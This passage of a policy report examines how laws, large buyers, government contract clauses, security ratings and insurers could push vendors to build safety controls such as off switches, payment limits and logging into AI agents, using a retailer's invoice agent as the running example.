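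The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would instead require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a government testing program before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for those that don't. It would apply to the retailer's agent only through the model it runs on. Each bill's starting date depends on when it becomes law, and both lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

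### Rules that freeze technology

A common objection to safety rules is that they lock in the technology lawmakers had in mind. For instance, a law requiring a clerk to approve every payment would give vendors no reason to develop a better check.

Lawmakers can require a result and let developers choose the method, so that developers can switch to a better one without waiting for a new law. For example, the 2026 amendments to the European Union's AI Act ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that can easily produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The EU lists filters, refusal training and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, but judges their adequacy by the current state of the art.

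A firm can't be sure in advance which safety controls a court or regulator will consider adequate. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity as well as harmful activity. They propose smaller penalties, or in some cases no liability, for firms that meet a safety standard. This would help a retailer that wants to know how much logging is enough. But complete protection would remove the retailer's reason to do more than the standard requires, even if it knew that its agent was unusually dangerous.

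Moore similarly worries that software liability could slow innovation and scare away volunteers who write free code. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive both exempt free software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such code into a product it sells is still responsible for the product.

### Burdens on small firms and compliance on paper

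Rules can also favor large companies, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If documentation and testing cost $200,000, a vendor with 100,000 customers spends $2 per customer, while one with 1,000 customers spends $200. A specialist that already struggles to compete with platform bundles might leave the market.

The EU has eased the AI Act's requirements for smaller companies. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to firms with fewer than 750 employees and either annual revenue of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. According to Orrick, these firms get simpler documentation, more proportionate quality checks and their own caps on penalties.

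Easing the rules for small developers can leave a gap when a control is only as good as its weakest part. If a small toolkit maker doesn't have to log what its software does, a retailer using that software can't trace a bad payment. It would be safer to reduce small developers' paperwork but still require logging, perhaps with public money for a shared logging component they could all use.

A third objection is that firms will produce documents instead of improving security. US banking rules, for example, require a written security program and procedures for assessing risk. Moore saw advantages in such rules, which don't depend on a particular technology and are easy to check, but called the approach "at best a qualified failure" because security remained so poor.

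Regulators could ask deployers for measurements instead of written procedures. A rule might require a deployer to run an unannounced drill each year, cancel its agent's credentials, and report how long the agent could still make payments. If the agent could still make payments for four hours, the deployer couldn't satisfy the regulator with a written procedure that specified a five-minute limit. The drill result could also serve as evidence if a supplier later sued over payments the agent made during those hours.

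## What large buyers and insurers can demand

A large customer can ask a vendor to run a safety drill without waiting for a law to require it. To keep that customer, the vendor may have to build controls that smaller customers never asked for. An insurer can put similar pressure on deployers by charging them more, or refusing to cover them, when a control is missing.

### How one buyer can change the product for everyone

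Suppose a vendor earns a margin of $5 million a year on its agent, and 10% of that comes from customers who insist on an off switch. The switch would cost $400,000 to build, but the vendor would lose $500,000 a year without it, so it builds the switch and recovers the cost within ten months. Giving the switch to every other customer then costs very little, so the retailer may get one without asking.

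The vendor could also offer the switch only in a premium version. Suppose maintaining two versions costs $60,000 a year, and 200 of the other customers would each pay an extra $1,000 a year for the switch. The vendor would make $140,000 a year from the premium version, so it charges for the switch. If only 40 customers would pay, the vendor would lose $20,000 a year and do better to give everyone the switch. Microsoft offered detailed email logs only with a premium license until the 2023 breach of government email.

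The wording of a requirement can decide whether a safety control reaches all of a vendor's customers or only those who buy a premium version. A vendor can satisfy "the product must offer an off switch" by including one only in the premium version, but that would not satisfy "the standard product must include an off switch". But the large buyer gains nothing from the second wording and may pay more for it, because the vendor will want to make up for the lost premium sales.

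Buyers also have to want the same control. If the $500,000 in annual revenue comes equally from two customers who want incompatible switches, each switch costs $400,000 to build and protects only $250,000 a year. The vendor may then build neither, especially if it suspects the customers are bluffing about leaving.

### The US government's clause for AI

In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, issued a contract clause for AI that took effect on October 19. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the clause covers chatbots and agents that the government buys and that handle its data, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally.

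The clause is mainly about protecting government data, but some of its terms concern safety. The table combines Wiley's summary with the terms reporter K. Sophie Will quotes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

| What the contractor must do | How the government can check |
|---|---|
| Report, within seven days, a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful | Run its own automated assessments |
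| Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Mostly rely on the contractor to notice and report it |
| Use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors | Read their attestations and the contractor's records of its vetting |
| Supply guidance, documents and technical capability when compliance depends on how an agency sets up the AI | Try the settings itself |

The automated assessments are the strongest of these checks because they don't rely on what the contractor reports. The government can test for safety, among other things, and can "suspend use of the LLM at any time" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind most agents). But if its staff test only the model, they will miss faults in an agent's tools and permissions. An agency could also use a weakened agent for up to a week before hearing about the change. An agency that wants a payment limit or a recovery drill would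 probably have to add its own requirement.

Sellers resisted even this buyer. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Microsoft and Nvidia also had major objections to the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), a contractors' trade association, asked for a phased start and lighter compliance work.

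GSA relaxed the clause in several ways. Subcontractors now have duties under it only if they handle government data. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the AI can't exceed 25% of the order. But the final version is stricter on suspension. The June draft let the government suspend a model only until the contractor had dealt with the problem, and Will found no such limit in the final text.

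### Software attestations become optional

The US government had already tried to use its purchasing power to make ordinary software safer. Biden administration rules required agencies to get a signed form from a software maker before using certain products. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the form as a self-attestation, in which the maker declared that it followed secure development practices.

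The White House budget office withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. Its director called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and set their own policies for checking it, but they can now choose whether to use the form or require a list of a product's components (Mayer Brown, 2026, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*).

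Vought's criticism is partly right, because a signed form shows what a company promised, not how well its controls work. But making the form optional splits up the government's demand. In the off-switch example, suppose the $500,000 came equally from ten agencies and only six kept the requirement. The vendor would then risk losing $300,000 a year, too little to cover the $400,000 cost within a year. If each of the six agencies also asked for different evidence, the vendor would have to prepare six sets.

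### Japan's star ratings

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has designed a shared security rating to replace the separate checklists that large companies have been sending their suppliers. With separate checklists, a supplier with 20 customers might have to fill in 20 forms. The rating covers a company's security in general, rather than its AI agents.

*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) describes three levels in the rating system. For three stars, a company declares that it takes basic measures and a security expert confirms the declaration. Four stars require certification by an outside body. Five stars are for fields such as defense and critical infrastructure. A public register lists the companies that pass, so a buyer can look up a supplier before signing a contract.

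To predict how companies will respond, Kanai and Matsuura extend the Gordon–Loeb model to include the business a firm could win or lose. Moving up a level pays when

θ > (extra cost − extra security savings) / extra profit

where θ is the share of the market that has adopted the ratings, and the extra profit is what the firm would gain from the higher level if the whole market had. A company without stars can't sell to buyers that use the ratings, so its first step up protects all of its existing business. Later steps bring only some additional business.

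The table shows the amounts that Kanai and Matsuura's parameters imply, in no particular currency.

| Step | Extra cost after security savings | Extra profit if the whole market uses the ratings | Share of the market needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stars to three | About 10,500 | 100,000 | 11% |
| Three stars to four | About 13,300 | 20,000 | 66% |
| Four stars to five | About 29,500 | 30,000 | 98% |

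The second step costs about as much as the first but brings in much less business, so companies need a much stronger incentive to take it. Investment therefore rises in jumps. For example, a firm may ignore the ratings when 10% of the market uses them but start responding to them at 11%.

Kanai and Matsuura suggest that the government create the necessary early demand through its own purchasing. But demand isn't enough if the ratings are too expensive. When Kanai and Matsuura add 100,000 to the cost of every level, no company joins, even if the whole market uses the ratings.

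Making the lowest level, three stars, cheaper can also backfire. If its cost falls from 60,000 to 50,000, companies join once about 3% of the market has adopted the ratings. But moving from three stars to four now costs about 20,600 after security savings and brings in at most 20,000, so every company stops at three. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap".

Buyers could prevent this by reserving more business for four-star suppliers. If the extra profit from the fourth star rose from 20,000 to 30,000, earning it would be profitable once about 69% of the market used the ratings. A subsidy that companies kept when they moved up would also help, because it would not change the difference in cost between the levels.

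These percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts. The ratings weren't yet in operation when Kanai and Matsuura wrote, so they had no data to test the model. They also treat companies as identical and assume that each chooses a level once, from scratch. In practice, a company that has earned three stars might be able to reuse some of that work to earn a fourth.

### A bank's letter to its suppliers

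Private buyers can also press vendors in public. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He wrote that during the previous three years, attacks on suppliers had forced the bank to cut some suppliers off from its systems. He urged software companies to give security at least as much priority as new products, to ship secure default settings, and to give customers continuous evidence that their controls work instead of relying on annual compliance checks.

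One of Opet's examples was an AI service that organizes staff calendars and connects directly to the company's email. Such a service is useful, but an attacker who takes it over can read confidential messages. The retailer's invoice agent carries a similar risk.

JPMorgan spends about $18 billion a year on technology, so vendors have good reason to listen to it. But JPMorgan's open letter to vendors isn't binding, and it's hard to tell which products changed because of it. The bank can also get what it wants through private contracts, so a vendor might give JPMorgan continuous evidence about its controls and keep sending everyone else an annual certificate. Changes to default settings are more likely to help small customers, because a vendor usually ships the same defaults to everybody.

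### How an insurer could reward a control

An insurer has its own money at stake when a control fails. Suppose the retailer has a 20% chance of losing $1 million to fraud this year, and an insurer covers the whole loss for a premium of $200,000, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. A payment limit that costs the retailer $30,000 would lower the chance of fraud to 12%, which would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $80,000. If the insurer takes $50,000 off the premium in return for the limit, the retailer gains $20,000 after paying for the limit, and the insurer gains $30,000.

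Without the discount, the retailer has no financial reason to buy the limit, because the insurer pays for any fraud. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers usually reduce it by making the customer pay part of each loss. If the retailer had to pay the first $250,000, the limit would save it $20,000 on average, which is still less than the $30,000 cost.

An insurer could also make the control a condition of cover, for example by requiring a clerk to confirm every change of account number. It could also exclude losses from payments made by any agent without a payment limit. Conditions and exclusions are simpler than discounts because the insurer doesn't need to calculate exactly what a control is worth.

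US officials hoped ordinary cyber insurance would work this way. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) quotes the Department of Homeland Security's expectation that insurers would encourage good practice by basing premiums on each customer's "level of self-protection".

### Why insurers may not ask for much

To set the right discount for a safety control, an insurer has to know how much the control reduces losses. Even with claims from several thousand similar customers, it might need a year to detect that a control had halved a 2% risk, and by then the customers' agents might run on different models. An insurer that can't measure the reduction will charge similar premiums to customers with and without the control.

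Losses that hit many customers at once are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. On average, it will pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $25 million is well below one in 10,000. But if the only danger is a flaw in a model that all the customers use, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

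The average payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer must hold far more in reserve in the second. If its investors want 5% a year on those reserves, holding $25 million adds $1,250 to each customer's premium, while holding $1 billion adds $50,000. A policy with $10,000 of expected claims in the second case would cost about $60,000, and few retailers would buy it. The insurer is more likely to cap its payouts or exclude the risk, and it has no reason to reward a control against a loss it doesn't cover.

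Competition can also weaken an insurer's demands if the insurer lacks good data on which controls work. Suppose a recovery drill costs the retailer $8,000 and reduces expected claims by $12,000. An insurer with the data to know this could require the drill, cut the premium by $10,000 and win customers from less strict rivals. If the insurer isn't sure that the drill works and offers only $5,000 off, the retailer will prefer a rival that asks only for a short questionnaire.

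### Who covers agents and who excludes them

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover harm a business does to others. These exclusions took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors or professional mistakes.

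In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, including those from agents. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

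Other companies sell cover for AI. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording to its policies to confirm that they cover security failures caused by AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering insurance against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Insurers at the Lloyd's of London market back this insurance, and Armilla assesses each tool before offering cover. The company behind AIUC-1 links insurance to that certificate, and ElevenLabs insured its voice agents this way in early 2026.

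None of these policies would necessarily pay for the retailer's false invoice. A policy that covers break-ins might not cover a payment that the agent had permission to make, and one that covers poor performance might not cover deliberate fraud. The retailer would have to ask the insurer before buying whether the policy covers a case like this.

### A deposit in place of a policy

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different arrangement, in which the company that provides an agent backs its promises with a deposit. The provider might promise that its agent will pay only accounts on an approved list. It records the promise on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can secretly alter, and locks up money there to pay claims. Catalini and colleagues also favor financial guarantees.

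While the agent works, software records each action it takes through a tool and sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the record. If anyone later alters the record, it will no longer match the fingerprint. If the customer makes a claim, the provider has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. The customer receives a fixed sum if the agent broke the promise, or if the record is missing or altered. This gives the provider a strong reason to keep complete logs, much as American banks had once they were required to prove their customers wrong.

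The researchers tested the system on three collections of agent tasks. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents' software to record permissions and other details in a structured form. It raised false alarms in about 7% of cases. It can enforce only promises that a program can check, such as a payment limit, and it depends on the provider installing the recording software correctly.

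Correlated losses would still be a problem. Suppose a provider deposits $1 million and promises $100,000 per violation. If one flaw affects 1,000 customers, the first ten claims use up the deposit and the other 990 customers must wait for the provider to add money. A dishonest customer could also trick the agent into breaking a promise and collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to fool it. Providers would probably respond by keeping payouts small.

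### What cyber insurance has achieved

Insurers have sold policies against ordinary computer crime for more than 20 years, so there is some evidence of how much insurance improves security. A 2019 study by Romanosky and colleagues examined cyber policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Some insurers charged every customer a flat rate, and others set premiums mainly by the customer's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted premiums for the customer's security controls. A few insurers with little loss data had looked at their competitors' prices.

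Around 2021, after ransomware attacks led to expensive claims, cyber insurers raised premiums sharply, and many refused to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor login. That requirement probably did more to spread multi-factor login than years of advice. But premiums began falling in 2023 as insurers competed for customers. A 2021 report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

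Insurers often check a customer's controls properly only after a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor login, but Travelers found that it did so only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. The case gives other applicants a reason to answer carefully, but Travelers might have prevented the attack by checking the login before selling the policy.

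Insurance could even reduce security. In the model by Massacci and colleagues, companies fear large losses and will pay more than the expected loss to avoid them. Suppose the retailer faces an expected loss of $100,000 but would pay up to $130,000 to eliminate the risk. Without insurance, it would buy a control that eliminates the risk for $115,000. If it can insure the loss for $100,000, it buys the policy instead of the control.

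When many companies do this, attacks succeed more often and attract more criminals, so every company faces a greater threat. In the model, total spending on security falls whether or not the insurance is fairly priced. An insurer with no competitors may even require too little security, because frightened customers will pay higher premiums.

The model is theoretical, and its result about a dominant insurer depends on attackers responding quickly. The model also assumes that everyone already knows the risks, so it leaves out what a company might learn from its insurer. It doesn't apply to accidental errors, such as an agent paying the same invoice twice, because they don't involve an attacker who reacts to the retailer's security spending.

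### Small buyers and outsiders

A small retailer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A retailer paying $20,000 a year could normally recover no more than that after a $1 million fraud. The US government can impose its own terms. Wiley explains that GSA's clause overrides any conflicting terms from the contractor.

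Small buyers can copy what large ones ask for. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) notes that GSA's clause combines notice of a model change, access to the new model, and tests that the buyer runs. Zava recommends a similar structure for private contracts but warns that private buyers may not have GSA's bargaining power.

Small buyers could gain some bargaining power by acting together. If 2,000 retailers each bring the vendor a margin of $250 a year, their total is $500,000, the same as that of the large customers who insisted on an off switch. But they would all have to threaten to leave, and each would rather let the others do it. A trade association could negotiate for them if enough members would really switch vendors.

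Outsiders have even less influence. Large buyers mostly demand protection for themselves, which is why GSA's clause focuses on government data. Under Hua and colleagues' proposal, only people registered for a session can claim, so a supplier who receives a false invoice from the retailer's agent would normally get nothing.

An insurer considers outsiders' losses only when it has to pay for them. Suppose a filter on outgoing messages costs the retailer $30,000 and would prevent $10,000 of the retailer's expected losses and $90,000 of its suppliers'. If the suppliers can't make the retailer pay for their losses, the filter saves the insurer at most $10,000, so the insurer can't offer a discount large enough to cover the filter's cost. If the retailer is liable and its policy covers that liability, the filter saves the insurer up to $100,000, and the insurer has good reason to require it.
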